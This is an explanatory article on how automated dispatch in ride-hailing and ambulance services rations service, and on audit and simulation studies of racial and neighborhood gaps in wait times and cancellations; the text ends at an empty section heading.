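# How automated dispatch distributes scarce service across neighborhoods

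## How does a dispatch system decide who is served first?

Dispatch means deciding which vehicle goes to which request, and in what order, when there are too few vehicles to serve every request at once. Taxi companies, ambulance services, fire departments and delivery firms all do it. For decades, a person did this with a telephone, a radio and a map. Software now does much of the assigning. Here, "dispatch system" means the software and the people who work with it.

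Every dispatch system rations service, because a car sent to one rider is unavailable to the next. Some people therefore wait longer, pay more or go without. A lasting difference of this kind between groups or neighborhoods is a service gap. Several separate decisions can create or close a service gap, and the easiest way to find them is to follow one ride request and one ambulance call from start to finish.

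### A ride request

When someone in an outer district opens a ride-hailing app, the location of the idle cars already limits how soon one can come. In the older taxi trade, drivers decided for themselves where to wait. At Red Top, a taxi firm described on a University of Washington course page, drivers typed their zone number into a console, joined the queue for that zone and got rides strictly in queue order. Consoles like these had already taken over most of the human dispatcher's work. Taxi Library's *Taxi Dispatch Technology* credits them with removing the bottleneck at the dispatcher's desk and reducing the need for trained dispatchers.

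App drivers still choose where to wait, but the company now tries to steer idle vehicles to where it expects requests, which is known as repositioning. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023), an account of the ride-hailing company Lyft by its own staff, lists payments for repositioning among the tools used alongside the matching of cars to riders. These tools rely on a continuously revised software estimate of what a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn from then on. But some drivers keep to a few districts while others range widely, according to *HCRide* (Jiang, Yang and Wang, 2025), which analyzed data on more than a million orders. Drivers told the same researchers that they like to work near home, near airports or downtown.

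Next the rider sees a price and an estimated arrival time. Taxi meters typically charged a posted tariff, whereas Uber in Britain computes the price from the time of day, the trip's distance and duration, and any surge in demand. More recently, it has also factored in how far the driver must travel to the pickup and how busy the destination is. Uber says these newer factors raised some prices slightly and lowered others. Because of the pickup factor, a rider far from idle cars may pay more as well as wait longer. The rider may close the app after seeing the price and arrival time. Otherwise, the request goes to matching, where the system chooses which available vehicle serves which request.

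### Two cars and two riders

The obvious matching rule, closest-available, is to send the free vehicle that can arrive soonest. Uber began with this rule, according to its *Matching riders with drivers*, and found that it worked for most riders but left others with long waits. Uber and Lyft now both use batch matching, in which they collect requests for a few seconds and assign them together.

Azagirre and colleagues give a small case that shows the reason. Rider 1 asks for a car at six o'clock and Rider 2 asks shortly afterwards. The pickup times in minutes are:

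| | Rider 1 | Rider 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | 3 | 10 |
| Car B | 2 | 5 |

Under the closest-available rule, Car B goes to Rider 1 at once, which leaves Car A for Rider 2, and the two pickups take a total of 2 + 10 = 12 minutes. If the software holds the first request until the second comes in, it can send Car A to Rider 1 and Car B to Rider 2, for a total of 3 + 5 = 8 minutes. Rider 1 then waits one minute longer, plus the time on hold, while Rider 2 waits five minutes less.

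With thousands of cars, the calculation has the same form. The software gives each possible pair of rider *i* and driver *j* a weight *w*(*i*,*j*), a number for how good the match would be. It then picks the set of pairs with the largest total weight, using each rider and each driver at most once. That total is the objective function, the quantity an optimizing system maximizes or minimizes. Engineers choose what goes into the weights. At Lyft, the factors include predicted pickup time, trip duration, pay and how fully drivers are occupied (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026, *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II*).

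Minimizing the total wait ignores who does the waiting. If one assignment gives two riders waits of 1 and 10 minutes and another gives them 6 minutes each, the system chooses the first because it has the lower total, 11 minutes rather than 12, although one rider waits ten times as long as the other. Other objective functions would choose differently. When riders outnumber cars, even the best set of pairs leaves at least one rider without a car until the next cycle.

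Riders far from available drivers are at a particular disadvantage when cars are scarce, whoever they are. A long pickup takes up driver time, which leaves fewer free drivers and makes the next pickup longer still. Economists call this spiral the wild goose chase. Azagirre and colleagues note that the typical remedy is to delay assigning a request in the hope of a better match, or even to reject it. Many platforms also limit the search before matching starts. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company DiDi gathers open orders and free drivers at fixed intervals, then removes pairs that break rules on pickup distance or service range. A rider with no driver within those limits is left out of the matching.

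For the pairs that remain, the usual industrial method is to predict whether the driver will answer, whether the passenger will then cancel, and whether the driver will cancel. A hand-written formula turns these predictions into weights. Liu and colleagues replaced these steps with a single trained model and tested it in five cities in DiDi's international markets. Their system counts both pickup time and platform revenue toward the value of a match, so the model is trained for more than quick pickups.

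### When the driver says no

Drivers can refuse a match. At Lyft the driver has a fixed time to respond, perhaps ten or twenty seconds, and if the driver declines or ignores the offer, the request goes back into the pool while the rider waits. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *A Matching Mechanism to Reduce Uber/Lyft Customer Wait, Improve Revenue*, a refusal takes 10 seconds on average, so a rider at an airport whose trip pays poorly can wait two minutes while the first twelve drivers in line turn it down. To shorten the wait, Lyft offers one request to several drivers at once. Ekbatani and colleagues simulated this with Lyft's records and found faster matches and more completed ones, assuming drivers would keep accepting at the same rate.

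According to Uber's *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (2025), American drivers see the fare, pickup and drop-off before they accept a trip. *Using Information to Curb Racial Discrimination* (Knittel, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2024) explains that in the standard Uber app, the only thing drivers see about the passenger at that point is a rating, and the name appears after they accept. Drivers can therefore decline a trip because of its location, but they have to cancel an accepted trip to reject a passenger because of their name. Uber forbids drivers to avoid a neighborhood because of the people or businesses in it, but it also lets them decline any trip at their discretion, and no one can tell a driver's motive from a single refusal.

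Uber pays drivers extra to travel farther by setting a higher fare for the request with the longest pickup in an area. The car arrives if a driver accepts the request and neither side cancels.

### An ambulance call

An ambulance service decides the order of service mainly by triage, the sorting of calls by medical urgency. It charges no surge price, and its crews do not choose among offers as app drivers do. Drake, Pollitt and colleagues (2018) observed in *Data for Ambulance Dispatch* that call handlers in London work through questions that software puts on the screen, and use their own judgment about which set of questions fits. The answers place the call in a category. NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators* (2026) set a standard average response time of 7 minutes for Category 1, the most urgent, and 18 minutes for Category 2. For Category 4, the only standard is that nine in ten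 patients get a response within three hours.

Clinicians can change the order. Control rooms may hold some Category 2 calls for up to 5 minutes while a clinician decides whether the patient needs a closer assessment by telephone, and for 10 more while the patient waits for that assessment. If the time runs out, the call returns to its original place in the queue. For other calls, the control room gives advice over the phone and sends no vehicle, which is the closest the service comes to refusing a patient.

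A human dispatcher or the software then picks a crew. NHS England's *Call Triage and Dispatch* (2024), a specification for control-room software, requires the software to automatically send the nearest available ambulance to Category 1 and 2 calls. The software must also list vehicles, crew skills and arrival times so that a human dispatcher can allocate them. The Irish National Ambulance Service's *NASCC032 Call Taking Address Verification Dispatch* goes further on paper, requiring staff to send the nearest available resource to every emergency call.

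In practice, people decide more than those documents suggest. East Midlands Ambulance Service (2025) profiled Ann Jones, a dispatch officer who considers where crews are, what they can do and when they are due a break, and plans about 20 minutes ahead. Jones sends the ambulance whose paramedic has the right skills when two are nearby, but if only one is free, Jones sends it regardless of the crew's skills and watches for a better match.

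*New Heuristics for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento, 2024) reports that sending the closest available ambulance is the most popular dispatch policy in ambulance research. The weakness of this rule is that the closest ambulance may be the last one in its area, so the next caller there must wait for a crew from somewhere else. Guigues and colleagues describe an alternative that scores each zone for preparedness, meaning how well the free ambulances could answer its likely future calls. The most urgent patients still get the closest crew. For other patients, the software considers the ambulances that can arrive within a set time and sends the one whose absence least reduces the preparedness of the worst-prepared zone. A later study found that this version performed worse than sending the closest vehicle.

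The last decision is where to send the crew once it is free again. Many services send it back to a home station. The stations may be well placed for a full fleet, but once some crews are out, the remaining crews can be badly spread. London therefore had a desk whose staff moved ambulances between sectors to even out cover. Repositioning needs idle vehicles, however, and a busy service has few. Drake and colleagues also report that London had little room to do it. According to the service's own strategy, crews were at work for over 85 per cent of their time, and one person there spoke of being too busy to have "the luxury of putting staff in particular strategic places".

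### What to measure

Wait time is the time from a customer's request to the vehicle's arrival, not the estimate on the screen. Many studies of ride-hailing have used those estimates because the companies publish little else. Nock, Harper and colleagues (2023) point out in *Equity Effects of Rare Events on Transportation Network Company and Transit Riders* that even a former head of Uber conceded that the estimates differed from actual waits.

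Emergency services measure response time from the logging of a call to the first crew's arrival, but the exact start and stop points vary between services. In England, the clock for a Category 1 call starts no later than 30 seconds after the call connects. For less urgent categories, it can start up to four minutes after the call connects, and if an emergency vehicle takes the patient to hospital, it stops only when that type of vehicle arrives. In some studies elsewhere, the clock starts at dispatch, which leaves out any time the call spent in a queue.

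Coverage is the share of people or calls that a vehicle can reach within a set time. A call just outside the limit and one half an hour outside it count as equal failures. Cancellation rates measure how often drivers or riders call off trips after a match, and price is what customers pay for the same service. Unmet demand is the hardest to observe because it consists of requests that the operator refused, that customers abandoned, or that people never made because service is poor. Chicago has recorded every ride-hailing trip in the city since November 2018, but its records omit people who saw a long wait estimate and took the bus.

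All these measures can mislead when they cover a whole city. The figures below are invented.

| District | Requests | Average wait | Reached within 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 700 | 4 min | 95% |
| North | 200 | 5 min | 90% |
| South | 100 | 14 min | 15% |
| Whole city | 1,000 | 5.2 min | 86% |

The bottom row alone would make the service look good. If half the people in South stop requesting service, the citywide average falls to 4.7 minutes, so service appears to improve. Low demand can in turn draw vehicles away from an area. England's 90th-centile standards, which set the time within which nine in ten calls should get a response, only partly guard against very long waits. If a district makes up less than a tenth of calls, all of its waits can exceed the 90th-centile time and grow longer without changing it.

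Real services also have differences that an average doesn't show. *National Ambulance Data January 2026* (2026), from the Association of Ambulance Chief Executives (AACE), gives a mean Category 1 response time of 8 minutes 8 seconds for England that month. The three fastest services averaged 6 minutes 51 seconds, within the 7-minute standard, and the three slowest averaged 9 minutes 18 seconds. Each service covers a region, so its mean may also conceal slower districts. In Shenzhen, Jiang and colleagues mapped average ride-hailing waits across 491 areas and found large differences between the business center and the suburbs, and between different hours in the same area.

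### Gaps between people and gaps between places

A person-level gap is a difference in service between people who make the same request at the same place and time. A place-level gap is a difference in service between neighborhoods, regardless of who makes the request. Researchers use different methods to find each, and a method that finds one well can miss the other completely.

Researchers typically measure person-level gaps with a paired test, in which matched testers make the same request but differ in one trait, such as race. Transfers Magazine's *The Equalizer* describes a large study of this general kind in Los Angeles, where students hailed more than 1,700 Uber, Lyft and taxi trips over nine weeks in 2017 from two central locations on the same rail line, recording each wait and cancellation. Keeping the location constant lets researchers attribute a difference to the rider, but as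 Nock and colleagues observe, it also means the test cannot detect longer waits that result from where people live.

Cobb, Mohan and colleagues (2024), in *Ride-hailing technology mitigates effects of driver racial discrimination*, simulated Chicago's recorded trips to estimate how driver discrimination and where riders live affect waiting times. In earlier tests, drivers had cancelled on Black riders up to twice as often. Enough discrimination to reproduce those cancellation rates added less than a minute to Black riders' average wait in the simulation, because the software quickly found another driver. With no discriminating drivers, Black riders still waited about 50% longer than white riders because of where they lived. The 50% figure depends on assumptions about how idle drivers move. In the preliminary version that Nock and colleagues published, idle drivers head for the nearest of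 the five busiest areas at that hour, which by itself would pull cars away from quiet districts. This assumption is a plausible guess about how experienced drivers behave.

Prejudice can also produce a gap in service between neighborhoods. A driver who declines every pickup in a neighborhood because of who lives there refuses Black and white riders alike, so a paired test comparing two such riders on the same corner would find no difference.

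## Did ride-hailing apps reduce the discrimination that taxi riders faced?

A taxi driver cruising for fares sees the person at the curb before deciding whether to stop, which makes it easy to refuse someone because of race. Researchers have tested for this since at least 1989, the date of the earliest taxi audit cited in *Ridehail Revolution* (Brown 2018), a dissertation on Los Angeles. In 1993 and 1999, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, and one of its predecessors tested taxis in Washington, D.C. They found that Black people hailing a cab faced discrimination 36 percent of the time. Taxis also served pickup requests 14 times more often in white neighborhoods than in Black ones, so service differed by neighborhood as well as by the rider's race.

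A Washington television station, WUSA9, later put a white decoy near a Black passenger and watched 53 cabs. According to HuffPost, 13 drove past the Black passenger and picked up the decoy. In the station's tests without a decoy, the longest wait was 14 minutes 45 seconds for a Black passenger and 5 minutes 44 seconds for a white one, though a maximum can reflect a single unusually long wait. MPR News' *Snubbed by cabbies?* (2014) noted that Washington and New York had strict penalties for drivers who refused people because of race or destination, but that drivers routinely passed Black and brown customers anyway.

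The most careful of these street tests was a small part of a study of ride-hailing apps, *Racial and Gender Discrimination in Transportation Network Companies* (Ge, Knittel and colleagues, 2016). Black and white students hailed taxis in downtown Seattle and counted the empty cabs that passed them. The first taxi stopped nearly 60 percent of the time for white students and less than 20 percent of the time for Black students. Black students watched six or seven taxis go by in a fifth of their attempts, while no white student saw more than four pass. The test included only 36 hails, but chance would very rarely produce a difference that large.

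These tests mostly counted refusals, which are hard to compare with app wait times measured in minutes. A fair comparison requires the same riders to request both taxis and ride-hailing cars at the same places.

### Taxis and apps on the same corners

Brown made that comparison in the 2017 Los Angeles test already mentioned. The eighteen students traveled back and forth between two sites about two miles apart, one in mostly white Culver City and the other on the border between a majority-Black and a majority-Hispanic neighborhood. They made 646 requests to Lyft, 624 to Uber and 434 to taxi companies. The students were all between 20 and 30, dressed plainly and had passenger ratings of at least 4.5 stars out of 5. They telephoned for taxis because the city did not allow street hailing at these sites and a taxi app had found no cars in 32 attempts.

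| | Taxi | Lyft | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait, white riders | 20.1 min | 5.0 min | 5.8 min |
| Average wait, Black riders | 30.8 min | 6.1 min | 6.7 min |
| Requests cancelled, white riders | 14% | 3% | 2% |
| Requests cancelled, Black riders | 26% | 7% | 6% |

After adjustment for rush hour and taxi company, Black riders waited 10 minutes 30 seconds longer than white riders for a taxi, 1 minute 4 seconds longer for a Lyft and 52 seconds longer for an Uber, according to Transfers Magazine. The taxi gap could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 6 to 15 minutes, but even the low end is several times the gap on either app. Asian and Hispanic riders waited about as long as white riders.

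In minutes, the gap on the apps was about a tenth of the taxi gap, but the proportional gap shrank less. Black riders waited 52 percent longer for taxis and, by the averages in the table, about 22 percent longer for Lyft and 15 percent longer for Uber. A 52 percent gap on a five-minute wait would have been about two and a half minutes, so most of the improvement came from faster service for everyone and a smaller part from more equal treatment.

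Cancellations were also much less disruptive for app riders. A taxi rider whose request failed got no ride, whereas Uber and Lyft assigned another driver after 18 seconds on average. Only four of the 1,270 app requests ended without a trip.

The reason taxis did so badly is less clear. Most failed taxi requests ended with no car, and Brown could not tell whether the dispatcher or the driver was responsible. In four cases a taxi came but the driver refused the rider. Two of those refusals, both of Black men, were over payment, and one driver wanted cash in advance for fear that the rider would not pay. Brown suggests that automatic payment, passenger ratings and easy complaints all make app drivers less likely to refuse. These explanations are reasonable, but the test compared whole services, so it could not separate the effect of each feature.

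The results may make taxi service look better than it normally was, because some drivers came to recognize the study's repeated trips and waited nearby for the next one. Over the study, the share of taxis that failed to arrive within an hour fell from 15 percent to about 6 percent.

### Seattle and Boston

Two earlier experiments examined more closely the bias that remained on the apps. In August and September 2015, Ge and colleagues had four Black and four white students travel seven set routes in Seattle on weekday evenings. The students took 581 trips with UberX (Uber's standard service), Lyft and Flywheel, an app for calling ordinary taxis. The researchers used screenshots from each stage to measure separately the wait for a driver to accept and the wait from acceptance to pickup.

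Black riders' requests took 16 to 28 percent longer to be accepted on UberX and Lyft, though the average acceptance took less than half a minute. On UberX, the larger difference came after acceptance. Drivers took an average of 5 minutes 16 seconds to reach Black riders and 4 minutes to reach white riders, and the gap was still around 30 percent after adjusting for the wait the app had predicted. On Lyft, both groups waited an average of 4 minutes 44 seconds.

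Flywheel riders of both races waited just under seven and a half minutes after a driver accepted their request. Flywheel's drivers were taxi drivers, like those who had driven past Black students at the curb, but the app didn't show them the rider's photo. Hiding the rider's face may have prevented discrimination. Alternatively, as Ge and colleagues point out, the taxi drivers who signed up for Flywheel may already have been less inclined to discriminate.

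The Seattle design had some weaknesses. It compared different people, who might have used their phones or stood at the curb differently. One Black student left partway through, and white men ended up making more trips than Black men on a route through downtown, where cars were probably easier to get. The researchers had not expected drivers to accept a request and then cancel, so they had not clearly told the students to record cancellations.

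The researchers changed the design for Boston. Eight travelers each carried two phones, one with an account under a distinctively Black name and the other with an account under a white-sounding name. The researchers chose people whose appearance would fit either name, so they could compare the service the same person received under each. The travelers requested 911 of the planned 1,000 rides between November 2015 and March 2016, before payment problems and account closures by Uber ended the experiment.

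UberX drivers cancelled on 10.1 percent of requests under Black names and 4.9 percent under white names. For men the rates were 11.2 and 4.5 percent, and for women 8.4 and 5.4 percent. These figures include trips that the traveler gave up on after 20 minutes because the driver had accepted but then made no attempt to come or drove the other way.

The difference in cancellations was concentrated in areas with low population density, where a Black man's name raised the cancellation rate by 15.7 percentage points. Elsewhere the name had no effect. Drivers cancelled only 66 requests in the whole experiment, so the overall doubling of the cancellation rate is a more reliable finding than the split by density. *Racial discrimination in transportation network companies* (Ge, Knittel and colleagues, 2020), the peer-reviewed version, still focuses on that doubling but covers only Boston. On Lyft,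 the name had no effect on cancellations. On Uber, riders with Black names did not wait measurably longer, despite the extra cancellations.

### What the driver sees, and when

Lyft's equal cancellation rates do not mean that its drivers were fairer, because they could reject riders without canceling. At the time, a Lyft driver saw the rider's name and photo with the request and could ignore it, and the rider would notice at most a slightly slower match. Uber showed the name only after the driver accepted, so a driver who objected to the rider had to cancel, which the rider could see and a researcher could count.

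*The Roots of Bias on Uber* (2018), a study of drivers' online discussions, found that experienced drivers sometimes canceled rides to avoid certain passengers and areas, and faced few if any consequences.

Ge and colleagues therefore suggested that, if some drivers are going to discriminate anyway, showing them the rider's name before they accept a request might do riders less harm. A declined request goes to another driver within seconds, whereas a cancellation may come after the rider has waited several minutes. If the app hid the name altogether, which is the more obvious remedy, a driver who would have cancelled might instead pick the rider up and leave a low rating.

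Some platforms removed signs of race and gender from the initial request. Mejia and Parker, in *When Transparency Fails*, tested the result on a major platform in Washington by varying riders' names and profile pictures. *New research finds racial bias in rideshare platforms* (2020) dates the experiment to October and November 2018. The bias at the request stage was gone, but it persisted in cancellations, after drivers had accepted and could see the rider's picture. Drivers cancelled on 8 percent of riders from underrepresented racial groups and 3 percent of white riders, according to JBHE's *University Study Finding Persisting Racial Bias by Ridesharing Drivers*. Cancellation rates for nonwhite riders were lower at peak times, when drivers earn more, which suggests that some drivers discriminated less when they would lose more money by cancelling.

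That same autumn, Knittel and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in the Uber app, with 10,800 drivers in Boston, Los Angeles and Seattle. A third of the drivers kept the normal screen, a third saw the passenger's rating in larger, recolored type, and a third saw the passenger's name before accepting. Among drivers with the normal screen, cancellations rose with the likelihood that a passenger's name belonged to an African American. The more prominent rating eliminated this pattern. Showing the name before drivers accepted had little effect on cancellations.

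The result for earlier names does not fit well with the idea that timing explains everything, because biased drivers who could decline at the start should have had less reason to cancel later. Perhaps many drivers accept without reading the screen carefully, which would also help explain why displaying the rating in larger type mattered so much. The passengers were real customers using their own names, so the link between name and cancellation could partly reflect other differences between their trips. The effect of the larger type is more convincing because the researchers assigned the screens at random. Two of the researchers worked for Uber.

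The rating result suggests that some drivers used race to guess how a passenger would behave, and did so less when they noticed better information. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) similarly found that customers were too pessimistic about ethnic-minority drivers and that reviews helped to correct this. A prominent rating is less useful to passengers who have taken few trips or whose low ratings came from biased drivers. The second problem did not appear in Seattle or Boston, where drivers gave Black and white riders very similar scores.

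### Why more cancellations did not always mean longer waits

Studies in Seattle and Los Angeles found that Black riders waited longer for Ubers, but a study in Boston did not. Part of the reason for the difference is that extra cancellations have little effect on the average wait. If Black riders face five extra cancellations per hundred requests and each adds five minutes, their average wait goes up by only 15 seconds.

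The Boston experiment was too small to reliably detect a modest gap in waits. Ge and colleagues calculated from the Seattle data that they would need about 400 trips to detect a 10 percent difference in UberX waits and about 1,700 to detect a 5 percent difference. They had 349 usable UberX trips. Their analysis of waits also left out 46 trips, across both apps, that had an earlier cancellation, although a biased driver would have delayed the rider most on those trips. They attribute the lack of a measured gap to Boston having more drivers nearby, so a replacement could arrive quickly. They may well be right, but the experiment's limits could easily have hidden a modest gap anyway.

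By the same arithmetic, the gaps in the other two cities are harder to explain. In Seattle, five extra cancellations per hundred would produce the 76-second gap only if each delayed the rider by about 25 minutes. In Los Angeles, Black riders' cancellation rate on Uber was four percentage points higher, so each extra cancellation would have to cause a delay of more than 20 minutes to account for the 52-second gap. Replacement drivers usually took much less time than that.

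Something else must have contributed. Some drivers may have accepted and then dawdled, or cancelled so quickly that the app never showed it. In Seattle, drivers may have taken longer to spot a Black passenger if they were expecting a white one. Differences between the testers could also have contributed, since the Seattle and Los Angeles tests compared different people. The Boston experiment avoided that problem by varying only the name on each traveler's account, but this meant it could not detect drivers who reacted to a rider's appearance at the curb.

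The doubling of Uber cancellations in Boston is therefore better supported than any particular estimate of extra waiting time. The tests are consistent with an average delay on the apps of a few seconds to a little over a minute, in line with the Chicago simulation by Cobb and colleagues. A rider whose driver cancels late at night in a quiet district may wait much longer than the average.

### Riders and places outside the tests

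The Los Angeles testers were young, had good ratings and traveled between nine in the morning and nine at night. The results may not hold for an older rider, a new customer or someone leaving a late shift. With only two locations, the test also had little chance of finding a pattern like Boston's, where the bias appeared only in some kinds of areas.

When testers ride from their own neighborhoods, the effects of race and neighborhood can be hard to separate. *A Report on the Experience of Racism for Uber Riders and Drivers* (Piracha, Connelly and colleagues, 2025) describes 450 Uber rides taken this way in Melbourne in early 2023, divided equally among African, East Asian and white Australian testers. Average waits ranged only from 5.2 to 5.4 minutes. Drivers cancelled on 8.7 percent of African riders, 14 percent of East Asian riders and 17.7 percent of white riders, the reverse of the American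 pattern.

The Melbourne result is weak evidence that drivers favored African riders, because the testers chose their own trips. Most trips started from what were probably the testers' homes, so the African testers traveled mainly in the outer north and west and the white testers in the richer east and south. Demand may have been higher in the richer areas, which would let drivers there be choosier. Nearly 87 percent of the drivers were nonwhite, so the researchers caution that the test did not measure white drivers' racism. African testers reported a discourteous driver on 6 percent of rides (about nine rides), compared with 2 percent (about three rides) for each of the other groups.

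The apps have also changed since the American experiments of 2015 to 2018. When Brown was writing, Uber and Lyft drivers learned the destination only after picking up the rider, and Brown gave this as one reason the apps reached neighborhoods that taxi drivers had avoided. Uber now shows its American drivers the drop-off point before they accept a trip, so a driver can avoid taking riders to a certain neighborhood without cancelling, and the rider sees only a slower match. A paired test would miss such refusals unless the same rider also requested trips from one corner to several destinations. The American experiments cannot show how often this happens now.

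## Do some neighborhoods still wait longer or pay more for an app ride?

Paired tests cover only the same few corners, so measuring how service varies across a city requires trip records from the whole city. Chicago publishes unusually good records, without names, but they leave out how long people waited and who they were. Cobb and colleagues estimated both by simulation.

### Replaying Chicago's trips

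The simulation replays one day of recorded trips with a fleet of simulated drivers. Chicago rounds each trip's start time to 15 minutes and gives its location only as an area, so the preliminary version that Nock and colleagues describe places each rider at a random time and intersection within those limits. The rider then waits there until a car comes.

Every eight seconds, the program tries to pair waiting riders with free drivers within 5 kilometers, then within 10 if it finds no one. If a rider or driver has several possible partners, the program chooses based on distance, the rider's wait so far and the driver's earnings. More drivers come online when free cars run short, and drivers leave after reaching an earnings target or after a long spell of low earnings. Idle drivers head for the nearest busy area. The team set the supply of drivers so that 95 percent of riders would get a car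 within 20 minutes.

The team also had to guess each rider's race. They used a national travel survey to work out how often Chicago trips at each hour start at home, end at home or do neither, and the program randomly assigns each trip one of these types at those rates. It treats the pickup area as the rider's home area if the trip starts at home, and the drop-off area if the trip ends there. It then picks a race at random in proportion to the home area's racial makeup, so it labels about 86 percent of riders from an area that is 86 percent Black as Black. For trips that neither start nor end at home, and for trips from O'Hare airport, it uses the racial makeup of the whole city.

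To model discrimination, the team made some simulated drivers refuse every Black rider. They raised the share of these drivers until the simulation reproduced the cancellation gap of about five percentage points that the Boston experiment had found on Uber. That took about 3.3 percent of drivers. The true share of drivers who discriminate could be higher, since a larger group who do so only some of the time would produce the same gap.

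In the early runs, these drivers lengthened Black riders' average wait by only two or three seconds. The published estimate is under a minute, roughly a tenth of what Cobb and colleagues give for traditional taxis. The software quickly rematches refused riders and gives priority to people who have already waited a long time.

The preliminary version may understate the harm of refusals. Its simulated drivers refuse a match at once, and the rider gets another chance eight seconds later, whereas a real driver can accept, keep the rider waiting for several minutes and then cancel. It also has plenty of spare cars. When Nock and colleagues increased the supply from 16 to 23 free cars for every 10 waiting riders, with the discriminating drivers still present, the total gap between Black and white riders narrowed from 9 to 6 percent. The gap would probably be wider when cars are scarce.

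In another run, the same 3.3 percent of drivers also refused Hispanic riders. The cancellation rate for Black riders then roughly doubled, to as much as 10 percent, even though the same number of drivers were refusing them. The team suspects that these drivers got stuck in neighborhoods where they would pick up almost no one, and kept turning down the people around them.

### Testing the 50 percent figure

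In the published simulation, Black riders still wait 50 percent longer than white riders when no drivers discriminate. Carnegie Mellon University's *Ride-Hailing Apps Mitigate Impact of Racial Discrimination* attributes this gap to having fewer drivers nearby, because Black Chicagoans live mainly in the south of the city, far from the busy districts around downtown. Cobb and colleagues estimate that if Black riders waited no longer than white riders, the time saved would be worth $4.2 million to $7.0 million a year. That is a small sum for a city with tens of millions of app rides a year, but an average value of time doesn't capture the harm a late car does to someone who is due at work.

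In these runs, a rider's race matters only because it is correlated with location. Two riders at the same corner have the same expected wait, so the racial gap is a gap between places, averaged over the people who live in each. In an invented example, riders wait 9 minutes in a district where 86 percent of people are Black and 5 minutes in one where 10 percent are, and the second district has four times as many trips. Those percentages are the averages for Chicago's majority-Black areas and for its other areas. Black riders then wait 7.7 minutes on average and everyone else waits 5.1, a gap of 50 percent, compared with 80 percent between the districts.

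The same example shows how much the guesses about riders' race matter. People who use ride-hailing tend to be younger and better educated than average, so the racial mix of an area's riders may differ from that of its residents. If only 70 percent of riders in the first district were Black, the gap between the groups would fall from 50 to 42 percent, which is still large. Another error makes the gap look smaller than it is. When a trip neither starts nor ends at the rider's home, the rider's race is guessed from the citywide mix, which hides any gap on those trips, even if Black riders often travel between two badly served places. I doubt either problem would overturn the result in a city as segregated as Chicago.

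The assumption about where idle drivers go matters more. *Not Minding the Gap* (Barajas and Brown, 2020) examined where Chicago's app trips begin. Its figures, as reported in Streetsblog SF's *Myth buster Uber and Lyft aren't addressing transit deserts* (2020), show that 36 percent of trips started in five areas: the Loop (the central business district), the Near West Side, Lakeview, West Town and Lincoln Park. None of these is on the South Side, so a simulated driver who drops someone off there and then heads for a busy area will usually drive away from the next South Side rider.

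Real drivers may be less single-minded than the simulated ones, and some have told researchers that they like to work near home. If many South Side drivers did so, waits there would be shorter than in the simulation. But the preliminary version probably narrowed the gap by having new drivers come online at random intersections, which scattered cars across quiet districts whether or not anyone would choose to start work there.

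The preliminary gaps were also much smaller than the published one. On three days that Nock and colleagues simulated without discrimination, Black riders waited 6, 8 and 9 percent longer than white riders, or 22 to 33 seconds. The gap reached 15 percent on another day, and on one day in July 2022 Black riders did not wait longer. Before publishing, the team planned to start drivers from their home zip codes, try other repositioning rules and rerun the days without airport trips. The published figure reflects that further work. Still, because two versions of one model produced gaps as far apart as 15 and 50 percent, the direction of the gap is more believable than its exact size.

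### Why Chicago and Seattle gave different answers

For nine consecutive days in February 2019, the Center for Neighborhood Technology, a Chicago nonprofit, collected the waits that Uber and Lyft quoted across the city. The center's *Is Ridehailing Equitably Available Across Chicago?* reports that, apart from the airports, quoted waits were shortest on the North Side and along the train line to O'Hare, and much longer on the Far South Side. The researchers then used census data to estimate the average wait for people of each race requesting a car from home. Estimated waits were substantially longer for Black and Hispanic residents than for white residents, especially in the morning, and the gaps were the largest of the ten cities studied.

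The gaps remained when the researchers looked only at households with incomes above twice the poverty line, so poverty alone does not explain them. A lack of local drivers does not explain them either, because relatively large numbers of drivers live on the South Side and in the southern suburbs. Many of them seem to go elsewhere to work, which lends some support to the way the simulation moves idle cars. The sample covers only nine winter days, but the gaps in quoted waits run in the same direction as the simulated ones.

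In Seattle, by contrast, UberX waits were longer in richer neighborhoods, after adjusting for the density of people and jobs. Ryan Hughes and Don MacKenzie of the University of Washington collected nearly a million quoted waits over two months in the summer of 2015. They found that each extra $10,000 of average neighborhood income was associated with a 2.3 percent longer wait. At that rate, riders in a neighborhood $50,000 richer than another would wait about 12 percent longer, or 36 seconds more on a five-minute wait. Neighborhoods with more minority residents had longer waits at some times of day and shorter ones at others, with an average difference close to zero.

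The layout of the two cities may explain some of the contrast. Chicago's Black neighborhoods are large and lie mostly on one side of the city, so drivers who move toward the busy center leave the whole area. A city whose poorer neighborhoods are close to downtown would not have this problem, because drivers heading for the center would pass through them.

Adjusting for density could also make a big difference. The invented figures below assume that 80 percent of poorer riders live in spread-out districts and 80 percent of richer riders live in dense ones.

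| | Poorer riders' wait | Richer riders' wait |
|---|---|---|
| Dense districts | 4 min | 4.5 min |
| Spread-out districts | 9 min | 10 min |
| Average over all riders | 8 min | 5.6 min |

Poorer riders wait less than richer riders in districts of the same density, but 43 percent longer when all riders are compared. The same-density comparison helps to show whether a company or its drivers neglect poor districts beyond what density would predict. The overall comparison reflects what riders experience and is closer to what the Chicago studies measured. Whether the same pattern held in Seattle depends on how dense its poorer neighborhoods were.

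Another problem is that quoted waits probably understate the gap between busy and quiet neighborhoods. A quote depends heavily on the nearest free car, and if that driver declines, the rider has to wait for the next one, which may be a block farther away downtown but ten minutes farther in a quiet district. The proportional gap would be unaffected only if quotes were too low by the same percentage everywhere. Neither the Seattle study nor the Center for Neighborhood Technology's could correct for this error. The simulation includes rematching, but its waits are modeled, so none of the three studies measured how long real riders waited.

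Brown found that Lyft trips in Los Angeles County reached neighborhoods that are home to 99.8 percent of the population. This is strong evidence that Lyft did not leave large populated areas completely unserved, which was a real change from taxis. Use was also strongly linked to household car ownership, which suggests to Brown that the app provided car travel where many people lacked reliable access to a car. But the 99.8 percent figure only shows where trips took place, and is little evidence of how long people waited or how many requests failed.

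### What riders pay

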